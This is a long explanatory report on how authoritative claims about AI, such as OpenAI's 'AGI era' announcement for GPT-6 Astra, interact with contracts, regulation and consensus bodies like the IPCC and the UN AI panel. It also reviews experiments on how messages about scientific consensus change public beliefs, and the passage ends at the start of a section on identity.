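# How Authoritative Claims About AI Capability Shape Regulation and Public Perception of Risk

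## What an authoritative declaration is

An authoritative declaration is a public statement of fact by a person or body whose position leads others to act on it without checking it themselves. Courts, health agencies, scientific panels and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) all issue them. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though no definition or test of it is generally accepted. Brockman also hedged at the briefing, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to an account from the news site The New Stack relayed in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).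 A statement like "Welcome to the AGI era" might change what people believe about AI, what one company owes another under a contract, or what a regulator does next. Which of these it can do depends only partly on whether it is true.

### Asserting a fact and declaring one

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1911–1960) pointed out that people use words to do things as well as to describe the world. They promise, resign, name ships and pronounce couples married. Philosophers call these speech acts. Saying something usually does not make it true, but someone with the right authority can make a colleague treasurer by saying "You are now Treasurer of the Corporation." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* sets out the conditions for this, which concern who is speaking, when and where. If they are not met, the act misfires. For example, a passer-by who declares an ocean liner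 the *Noam Chomsky* has not named it.

Austin's student John Searle, writing with Daniel Vanderveken, used the word "declaration" for acts of this kind, such as declaring war or adjourning a meeting. Declarations differ from assertions in their direction of fit, which can be illustrated with an example that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical. If the detective's list had not matched the cart, the detective would have needed to correct the list, whereas if the shopper's list had not matched, the shopper would have needed to change what was in the cart. An assertion works like the detective's list and a command like the shopper's. On Searle's account, a declaration has both directions of fit at once, because the speaker brings about a state of affairs by describing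 it.

Most authoritative declarations, as defined at the start, are what Searle calls assertions rather than declarations. When a panel of scientists announces that a chemical causes cancer, the announcement does not change how dangerous the chemical is. This report uses "declaring in law" for what Searle calls declarations.

A doctor can make both an assertion and a declaration on one form. The opinion that a patient died of a stroke is an assertion, which is right or wrong depending on the state of the body. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Physician's Handbook on Medical Certification of Death* (2023) tells doctors that the cause of death should be their "best medical OPINION" (capitals in the original), accepts that physicians will differ, and lets them write "probable" when they have no definite diagnosis. Pronouncing the patient legally dead is a declaration. The certificate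 that follows is a permanent legal record, and in some states nobody can bury or cremate the body without it.

A person's legal status as dead or alive usually matches the biological fact, but the two differed in the case of Donald Miller, an Ohio man who disappeared in 1986 and whom a county court declared dead in 1994. According to Debucquoy-Dodley (2013), Miller returned to Ohio around 2005 and later asked the court to undo the ruling because he wanted his Social Security number back. Ohio law gives a court three years to change a death ruling. Judge Allan Davis remarked that Miller appeared to be in good health, but told him "you're still deceased as far as the law is concerned" (*Walking dead invade Ohio*, Los Angeles Times, 2013). The 1994 ruling was false as an assertion but still held as a legal declaration. Searle's account allows for such cases, because some institutions need a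 person to settle what the facts are once an inquiry is over. When an umpire calls a player out, for example, the call stands for the purposes of the game even if the umpire saw the play wrong.

An assertion can have large consequences as well, but only through people who believe it. Officials may use the causes that doctors write on death certificates to decide which diseases get research money. Austin used the term perlocution for effects such as persuading or alarming someone, which a speaker can aim at but cannot secure merely by speaking. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a statement had such an effect, and they mostly do so with surveys. The two measures that matter most here are perceived consensus, which is the share of experts a person believes to agree on a claim, and risk perception, which is how likely and how serious people judge a harm to be.

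Someone who asserts something takes on the burden of justifying it. It is fair to answer an assertion with "How do you know?", but it is not fair to answer a conjecture that way. Greg Brockman offered a hedged opinion when he told reporters at a briefing "I think we're there" and left it to readers to decide for themselves. The Next Web turned this into a flat assertion in its headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

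### When the word AGI had legal force

A year earlier, the same word could have had legal effect. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest backer, long contained a legal trigger, a statement that by itself brings a rule, power or contract term into force. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology were to lapse once AGI arrived.

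Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare it too early, according to Fortune (2025). Willison cites a December 2024 report that an unpublished 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. It is hard to tell from outside how this profit threshold related to OpenAI's discretion.

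In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirmed that the AGI clause had ended.

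When a reporter asked Brockman in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any longer, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The effect of a formal declaration had changed with the contracts, not with what the model could do. In the summer of 2025 a declaration could have put Microsoft's rights in dispute, in December 2025 it would have sent the question to a panel, and by September 2026 it was only an assertion.

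### A finding, a judgement and a recommendation

Even a plain assertion often contains several claims. A doctor who tells a patient, "You have a serious heart condition and you need surgery," is reporting a finding (the arteries are narrow), judging how bad it is, and recommending a treatment. Evidence for the finding does not settle the other two. A second doctor can check the finding by repeating the scan, but calling it "serious" requires a standard for how much risk is too much. Whether surgery is wise depends on the alternatives, the dangers of the operation, and what the patient wants from the next ten years, which a cardiologist has no special knowledge of.

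OpenAI's statements about Astra's hacking ability also combine a finding, a judgement and an action. The finding is that the model can potentially discover and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI judged this ability "critical" in severity, and then limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Someone could accept the test results and think the label overblown, or accept the label and think that OpenAI should not have released the model at all. The three are tied together because a company that decides in advance which results earn which label has less room to argue about severity once the results are in. It can still revise the framework that sets the labels, and The Next Web noted that OpenAI has been rewriting its own since its models, under test, broke into the systems of the AI company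 Hugging Face.

A declaration can also omit the finding. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It gives a severity and a recommendation but names no system, ability, probability or date. It assumes the risk exists, so a reader who doubts that has nothing to check. The organisers kept it short to make such worries easier to voice, and the brevity lets people sign who disagree about nearly everything else.

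Keeping the finding and the recommendation separate matters most when one of them turns out to be wrong. A bad recommendation isn't evidence against the finding behind it, although people who feel misled may well treat it that way. The reverse mistake is to trust advice because it accompanies a solid finding, when the advice actually rests on something else. Any announcement that combines the two, such as the declaration of a pandemic, carries this risk.

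### Where the authority comes from

People who cannot check a claim have to go by who is making it. One ground for trust is expertise, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has seen many hearts. Expertise justifies trust only within the speaker's field, and speakers do not always notice when they have left it.

The authority of an office does not depend on expertise. Judge Davis needed no medical knowledge to rule that Miller was still legally dead, even though he could see that Miller was alive. The ruling was binding because of the position Davis held. Office makes it possible to declare a fact in law, but it does not guarantee that the fact is true.

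Agreement among many people can also give a declaration authority. A consensus statement is issued in the name of a group of experts who have agreed on its wording. It carries more weight the more independently its members examined the evidence, since a hundred people who all relied on one report add little to that report. An open letter also relies on numbers, but its signers need not all be experts. The Center for AI Safety said it wanted its letter to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously, which makes the letter a statement about opinion more than about AI. Its website sorts the signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes a US congressman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

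The most important ground for authority in AI is sole access to the evidence. Before a release, the developer has the model, runs the tests and chooses which results to publish. Its position is something like that of a witness, and speech-act theory treats testifying as a separate act from asserting because the speaker invokes the authority of having been there. But reporters at a product launch have few means of cross-examining the developer as a court would. The developer is also selling a product. In Siegler's reading of the September briefing, "AGI" had become a marketing term, and OpenAI had no reason not to use it as one.

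Speakers can also rely on the authority of others. Brockman told reporters that the US government had looked at Astra before release and had not asked for changes. The Next Web said this claim was weaker than it sounds. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give agencies access for up to 30 days before a broad release, but participation is voluntary and the order expressly creates no power to approve models, so the government could not have cleared Astra.

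### Four kinds of claim about AI

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, or cannot, do a stated kind of thing at a stated level. Such claims come from four kinds of speaker:

- Company executives speak in their own words to reporters and investors, as Brockman did, and no rule fixes what follows.
- Companies make threshold decisions, finding that a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, defined in advance by a company or a law, at which extra safeguards or duties apply.
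- Government officials and scientific panels issue findings under powers that a law or an order gives them.
- Signers of open letters put their names to a shared sentence or two, usually about risk, and hope that the names will carry it.

Executives make the loosest claims. Days after the Astra launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Strictly, neither statement meets the definition of a capability claim, because neither specifies a level. OpenAI's charter does specify one, which Franzen (2026) quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web gave the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A model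 could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other.

Threshold decisions are more exact, but "over the threshold" can mean two things. The developer may have shown that the model has the ability in question, or it may have made a precautionary designation, treating the model as over the threshold because its tests cannot rule the ability out. OpenAI's handling of Astra seems to have moved from something like the second to the first. In August the company slowed the release after determining that the model *could* reach the critical level, and by September it had designated the model as having reached it.

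Official findings are the most likely to carry legal force. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the European Union, an alert from a scientific panel is one of the grounds on which the European Commission can evaluate a model already on the market. Neither the US designation nor the EU alert is permission to release a model, which is why The Next Web concluded that the binding classification of Astra was still OpenAI's own.

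### Three kinds of reversal

A reversal is the withdrawal or contradiction of a statement by the body that made it. Reversals look much alike in the news, but they happen for different reasons, as death certificates show. A doctor who enters the chain of causes in the wrong order and later fixes it is correcting an error, because the evidence was adequate all along. If an autopsy reveals something the doctor could not have seen, the National Center for Health Statistics wants the certificate amended immediately. That is updating on new evidence, and the first entry may have been perfectly reasonable when it was made. A doctor may also record a particular type of dementia as certain, with no diagnosis to support it, and later take it back. That doctor is withdrawing a claim that was never well supported, and should have written "probable" or left the type open.

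To tell an honest update from a retreat from an overclaim, readers can check what evidence a body had when it made its original statement and how much confidence it expressed. The announcement of the reversal is a poor guide, because a body that overclaimed has a motive to say that the science has moved on, and its critics have a motive to treat even an honest update as an admission of overclaiming.

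A speaker who retracts an assertion no longer has to stand behind it, though not everyone who heard the assertion will hear the retraction. Undoing a legal declaration requires a rule, such as the Ohio Revised Code's *Administering estate when decree vacated* (2012). If a court finds within three years that a person declared dead is alive, it can cancel the decree, and the person can then recover property from whoever received it. But everything the executor did with the estate in the meantime remains valid.

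## How expert bodies arrive at a joint statement

How much weight a consensus statement deserves depends on how its authors came to agree. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes years to write a report, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used to run conferences at which a panel of outsiders settled a medical question in under three days.

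### An IPCC assessment

The United Nations set up the IPCC in 1988 to review research on climate change, and it has completed six full assessments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the IPCC's procedure as a possible model for AI. Governments and organisations nominate experts. The IPCC's bureau, itself made up of experts, picks authors from the nominees for their knowledge of the topic, while balancing regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines. Each author joins one of three working groups, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it. Lead authors write the chapters, and contributing authors send them data and technical text. Review editors check that each chapter reflects genuine controversies, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies.

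Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment together on the second. The authors must address every comment, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet on review. Under an older version of the rules, reproduced in the National Academies' *Appendix II*, expert review normally lasted eight weeks and never less than six.

The authors meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, rather than voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. They separately rate their confidence, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well its strands agree. These terms let an official compare a finding about rainfall with one about crop yields. The findings still depend on the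 authors' judgement, since two teams could read the same studies and choose different terms.

The last step is approving the Summary for Policymakers, the part that most people read. Scientists and government delegates go through it line by line and must reach consensus on each one. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes sessions that last a week and often run through the night. Governments accept the much longer underlying report as a whole. According to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*, the authors decide whether any change a delegation proposes to the summary is scientifically correct. Under these rules, a government can in principle block a true sentence but not add a false one.

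Something like this happened with the summary of the most recent synthesis report. According to a journalist's account relayed in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted the summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear. The published summary still stated that human activities, mainly through greenhouse gas emissions, had unequivocally caused global warming. Countries also differ in how much they can influence the text. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) documents the tactics delegates can use and the unequal participation in writing and approving the summaries.

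In return, governments cannot easily dispute a sentence they have approved. Bommasani cites research that found the summaries have a "perceived binding force" in UN climate negotiations. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues judge that line-by-line approval secures political support from 195 governments but slows the process and brings political bargaining into a scientific text.

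### An NIH consensus conference

The NIH ran its consensus programme from 1977 to 2013. A planning committee chose a topic, such as screening for a particular cancer, and wrote a few questions about it. The NIH then recruited a panel, usually about a dozen people, including doctors, statisticians and members of the public. Panelists could not be federal employees, have a financial interest in the answer, or have publicly taken a side. In later years, they received a systematic review of the published studies beforehand.

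For the first day and a half, researchers presented their evidence in open session and took questions from the panel and the audience. The panel then withdrew to write its answers, often late into the night. On the third morning it presented the draft to the audience, heard objections, withdrew again to revise it, and announced the result to the press that afternoon. The NIH described the statement as the panel's own and not as government policy. Doctors followed the statements less than the NIH had expected.

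The NIH panel worked like a jury, with the leading researchers as witnesses. At the IPCC, the leading researchers write the report themselves. They know the field better than the NIH panel did, but they are also assessing their own and their colleagues' work. The NIH panel was more independent but had far less time to spot a weak study, and its deadline put pressure on anyone who disagreed. In January 1997, an NIH panel declined to recommend routine mammograms for all women in their forties, and two of its members later attached a minority report.

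### What agreement costs

A group that publishes only what all its members can accept tends to leave out what they cannot settle. The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues objected in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that this range excluded the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would start to flow into the sea much faster. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but existing models could not reproduce this, and the panel had no agreed way to quantify it. The 2001 assessment had given an upper figure of 88 centimetres, so a coastal planner comparing the two could have concluded that the danger had shrunk, when in fact scientists had become less sure about the ice.

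The IPCC disclosed the omission in its 2007 summary. It added that faster ice flow might contribute another 10 to 20 centimetres and warned that larger values were possible, but the range was easier to quote than these caveats.

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, looked for a wider pattern by comparing earlier projections with what had happened since. They found that scientists had more often understated than exaggerated key aspects of warming. They attributed this to professional norms of restraint and scepticism, which may lead scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a dull one. The comparison covers only some aspects of the climate, and average temperature has tracked the projections fairly well, but the finding is evidence against the charge that the IPCC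 systematically exaggerates.

One argument for caution is that it protects credibility. A panel that wants to be believed for decades can lose more from one false alarm than from several understatements, and a single wrong date for the melting of Himalayan glaciers embarrassed the IPCC. This is a good reason to leave out a number that nobody can defend, but it doesn't justify publishing a range that looks complete when it isn't. The IPCC handled this better in 2021, when it gave a likely range for sea level rise and added a low-confidence statement that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions.

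### Why a count of experts can mislead

Statistics can be used to measure how much a panel loses when its members rely on the same evidence. Suppose *n* equally accurate experts each estimate some quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Averaging their estimates tends to cancel out the errors if *r* is 0, because the errors are unrelated, but achieves nothing if *r* is 1, because every expert makes the same error.

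The variance of a single expert's error, written *v*, measures how far off that expert tends to be. The average of *n* independent estimates has a variance of *v*/*n*. With correlated errors it is larger, *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance for *m* independent experts, *v*/*m*, and solving for *m* gives the effective number of experts:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number *m* is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Recruiting another 900 raises *m* only to 4.98, because it can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 5. Lowering the correlation to 0.05 would raise *m* for the original 100 to about 17. A panel therefore gains more from members with different methods and data sources than from extra members who think alike.

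Nobody can measure *r* precisely for a real panel, and the formula assumes that every pair of experts is equally correlated. Because *r* measures correlation between experts' errors, it does not count agreement among experts who separately found the right answer. But it is hard to tell from the number of signatures whether experts agree for that reason or because they share an error.

### The two international AI reports

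The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are AI's two rough counterparts to the IPCC. The first grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the team of more than 30 people who write it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how drafts go to subject experts, then to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The writers use the comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the text, so governments cannot veto any of it.

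The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of evidence and does not aim for consensus among its contributors. The 96 experts who contributed to the first full edition (2025) said that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The second edition sets competing views side by side. On jobs, for example, it says that some economists expect new work to make up for what AI displaces, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. Its disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser. A headline saying that "100 experts agree" with one of its findings would therefore be wrong.

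The UN panel comes closer to a consensus body. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for three years, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as chairs. The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members declare a "broad consensus" that does not commit any of them to every point. The report ends with seven areas in which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will add up to economy-wide growth.

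Agreement may have weakened the UN panel's report too. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel, in trying to be neutral, settled on a definition of AI that leaves out the people who build it. Salvaggio concedes that the report elsewhere traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, but expects policymakers to reuse the definition. The panel's independence has also come into question. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assesses.

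The two reports are not independent confirmation of each other. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN report also cites the Safety Report and shares its central idea, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for solid evidence may act too late.

Both reports date quickly. The first Safety Report came out in January 2025, when models trained to reason step by step were new and their implications uncertain. Later that year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that every major general-purpose model was now trained this way. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. The team published two interim updates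 by the end of 2025. The second full edition followed in February 2026 and drew on evidence from before December 2025.

The UN panel published its first report in July 2026, and its next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027. The first report cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become 2.7 to 5.7 times as long in the ten months between July and May. The July report could not take account of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The panel plans shorter briefs on urgent topics to fill such gaps, and Velasco and colleagues also call for faster reporting on AI. But faster reporting leaves less time for review. The UN panel had about three months for its entire first report, while the older IPCC rules set aside about two months for expert review alone.

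### Whether AI lacks a way to form consensus

Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it, and forming a consensus about what it means. Researchers and companies produce plenty of evidence on AI, and Bommasani considers the Safety Report the best summary of it. But experts have no established process for working through their disagreements. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to provide one. The conference drew more than 16,000 people in 2024 and has a standing among scientists that government summits lack. Bommasani suggests starting small, with a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers' views before and after.

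Laws depend on the answers to the technical questions Bommasani proposes. One is how to test the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act requires their developers to use "state of the art" methods, but scientists have not agreed on what those are. Another is whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models a law should cover. Some researchers defend this measure, some reject it, and others would use it only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

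Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is not the job of a scientific conference, and replies that NeurIPS already shapes scientific consensus through peer review, already invites papers on AI policy, and has widened its scope many times. This argument is most convincing for questions such as which tests to trust. It would be less convincing for whether governments should regulate AI at all, a question Bommasani deliberately leaves aside.

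A more serious objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before years of work brought them together, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them or on what research would settle the matter. The climate comparison is the weaker point, because AI systems can change substantially between drafts of a report, while the basic workings of the climate stay the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which excludes policy research, gives some support to the second point, because its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries could agree on what to study without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

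Bommasani also acknowledges that seeking consensus can sideline extreme outcomes, as it did with the ice sheets, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A NeurIPS process might therefore offer governments the least guidance on the risks that worry them most. The conference also depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, and many attendees work in it. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Such rules can exclude someone with a stake in a particular decision, but they do little about the employers, tools and assumptions that thousands of researchers share.

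Bommasani wrote the paper before the UN formed its panel, and warned in it that rival efforts to build consensus could fragment the field. NeurIPS would now have to work alongside a panel that already has a General Assembly mandate.

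## How news of expert agreement changes beliefs

Few people read consensus statements, but many hear a one-line version, such as "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening". Psychologists have tested this message in more than twenty studies, and it is news to most people. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reports that 1,104 Americans guessed, on average, that 67% of climate scientists had reached this conclusion.

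In 2002, the political strategist Frank Luntz warned that people's views on global warming would change if they came to think the science was settled, and advised keeping "the lack of scientific certainty" a primary issue in the debate. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) quote the passage in *The Gateway Belief Model* as an informal statement of their theory.

### The gateway belief model

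According to the gateway belief model, a message about expert agreement first makes people think that more scientists agree. This rise in perceived consensus makes them more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it. Their belief and worry then increase their support for public action. Perceived consensus is called the "gateway" because the other effects are supposed to pass through it. The message mentions no policy, so the model predicts that its effect on support will be mostly indirect and small.

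Each step has a coefficient, the change in the later quantity when the earlier one rises by one unit. Researchers often use the standard deviation as the unit, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the message raises perceived consensus by *a*, each unit of perceived consensus raises worry by *b*, and each unit of worry raises support by *c*, then the indirect effect of the message on support is *a* × *b* × *c*. The coefficients are usually well below 1, so the product is much smaller than any of them.

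As an invented example, let *a* be 0.5, *b* 0.2 and *c* 0.3. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations. To convert this into a share of the public, suppose that attitudes follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, so that the line between supporters and opponents runs through the peak. The curve's height there is about 0.4, so the shift moves about 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 of the public from opposition to support, raising support from 50% to about 51%.

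The actual coefficients from 2015 also imply a small effect on support. On scales from 0 to 100, the message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points. Each point of perceived consensus was associated with a rise of 0.12 points in belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 in belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 in worry. Worry also rose with each of the two beliefs. Support rose by 0.19 points with each point of worry and by 0.08 with each point of either belief. Multiplying the coefficients along each path from the message to support, then adding the products, gives a rise in support of about half a point out of 100.

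The 2019 study repeated the test on 6,301 Americans. Half of them read the 97% sentence and the other half sorted words. To disguise the purpose, the researchers mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and a new Star Wars film. Those who read the sentence raised their estimate of the consensus by 16.8 points, compared with 0.6 in the control group. Their support for action rose by 0.11 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.03 in the control group.

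### The test in 27 countries

Most of this evidence came from the United States until *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment with 10,527 people on six continents. One group read the 97% message, another read that message and that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis, and a control group read neither.

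The table shows the effect of the 97% message in both large experiments, measured as the difference between readers and the control group in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

| Outcome | United States (van der Linden and colleagues) | 27 countries (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
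| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

In both columns the effect gets much smaller after the first row. In the 27 countries, the 95% interval for worry ran from −0.01 to 0.10, which includes zero, although in a separate Bayesian analysis the data were about five times more likely if the message increased worry than if it did not. For support, the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.08, and the Bayesian analysis weakly favored no effect. The researchers concluded that a single message does not seem to be enough to change what people want from major policies.

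The two experiments conflict less than the table suggests. The table gives the American effects in standard deviations of the *changes* in people's answers, which vary less than the answers themselves. In standard deviations of the answers, the American effect on support was about 0.05, which lies inside the interval from the 27-country experiment. The international participants also had less to learn, since they put the consensus at 85% on average before reading anything. They were recruited through social media, and 68% had a university degree.

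Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues did not measure every belief beforehand, so they could not test the chain itself. Rode, Remshard and colleagues (2025), including van der Linden, pooled the available studies in *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* to test the full model. They concluded that highlighting the consensus does increase support for public action. All of these results are consistent with an indirect effect on support that is too small for most single experiments to detect.

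Adding that 88% of scientists call climate change a crisis did not increase worry, support or belief in a crisis more than the plain 97% message did, though it made people more confident in their estimates of what scientists think. Participants had already guessed that 84% of scientists would call it a crisis, so they learned little from the 88% figure. The researchers also suspect that 88% is too low to persuade, because it shows that some experts disagree.

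### What people infer about the scientists

Near-unanimity is also evidence about the experts themselves. Suppose 100 experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. About 60 will usually give the right answer, and a split of 97 to 3 will practically never occur. Someone who hears of such a split can infer that the experts are much more accurate than that, which is a reason to believe them, or that they did not judge independently. Perhaps they share a bias, which would be a reason not to believe them.

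In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants rated their own belief and the skill and bias of the scientists on either side. Among the 847 people who received no other information, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of agreement, or about 12 points between 50% and 99%. These participants also rated the scientists who accept human-caused climate change as both more skilled and more biased when agreement was higher.

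Orchinik and colleagues estimate that scientists' perceived credibility, mainly their perceived skill, accounts for up to about 40% of the effect of consensus on belief. The estimate was 45% in the main sample, 40% in a second and only 9% in a third. The researchers varied the level of agreement but could not directly control how skilled people thought scientists were, so these shares partly reflect correlations.

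The averages also hide large differences between participants. About a quarter tended to believe less as agreement rose, and 54% lowered their belief when agreement went from 97% to 99%. Some of this is probably noise from people answering the same question five times. But changes in participants' views of the scientists' skill predicted these reversals, while party, education and general trust in academic scientists did not. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by a further 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. Another paragraph, on institutional checks against bias, had a less certain effect.

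### The dispute over the causal chain

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalysed the 2015 data in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (Kahan, 2017) and objected that van der Linden and colleagues' statistical model tested the message's effect only on perceived consensus. The other links in their chain were correlations across everyone in the study, whether or not they had read the message. People who think scientists agree may also worry more, but that does not show that the message made them worry.

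Kahan then compared the groups directly. On the 0-to-100 scale, support for action rose 2.1 points more among readers than in the control group, a difference chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.11). Belief that climate change is happening did not differ significantly either. The differences in worry and in belief in human causes were statistically significant but small. Kahan calculated that the data on support were nine times more consistent with no effect than with an effect of the message.

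In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017) replied that an indirect effect can exist even when the total effect is too weak to detect. They blamed the weak results on uneven group sizes, with 989 people reading some version of the message and only 115 in the control group. They also pointed to their already completed study of 6,301 people, in which the message significantly affected every outcome. Kahan had anticipated this and argued that a sample that large can make a trivial difference statistically significant.

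The 2015 experiment was too imprecise to settle whether the message affects support. Kahan's figures imply a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way on the difference in support, while the coefficients in the gateway model predict an effect of half a point. The larger study is good evidence that the message has some effect on support, but Kahan is still right that the effect is tiny.

A larger sample does not settle whether perceived consensus changes people's other beliefs, because researchers can randomly assign who reads a message but not who then changes their estimate of the consensus. Attentive or obliging participants may raise their answers to every question, which would make perceived consensus look like the cause of the other changes. Kahan also noted that telling people a percentage and then asking them for it encourages them to repeat it. In the 2015 data, nearly a third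 of readers answered exactly 97% afterwards.

Researchers can examine the causal question by surveying the same people more than once to see whether perceived consensus at one time predicts belief later. John Kerr and Marc Wilson did this with 356 students and reported that it did not, contrary to the model. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach disputed their conclusion, arguing that partial tests on unrepresentative, observational data can mislead in either direction. Kerr and Wilson's own experiment, *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change and GM food safety* (2018), supports the model's first two links, from message to perceived consensus and from there to personal belief.

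It is also unclear how long the effects last. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues cite studies in which a change in perceived consensus was still detectable days or weeks later. Kahan cites an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov in which a consensus message raised belief in human-caused climate change at first, but the effect was no longer detectable after six months.

### Identity and resistance

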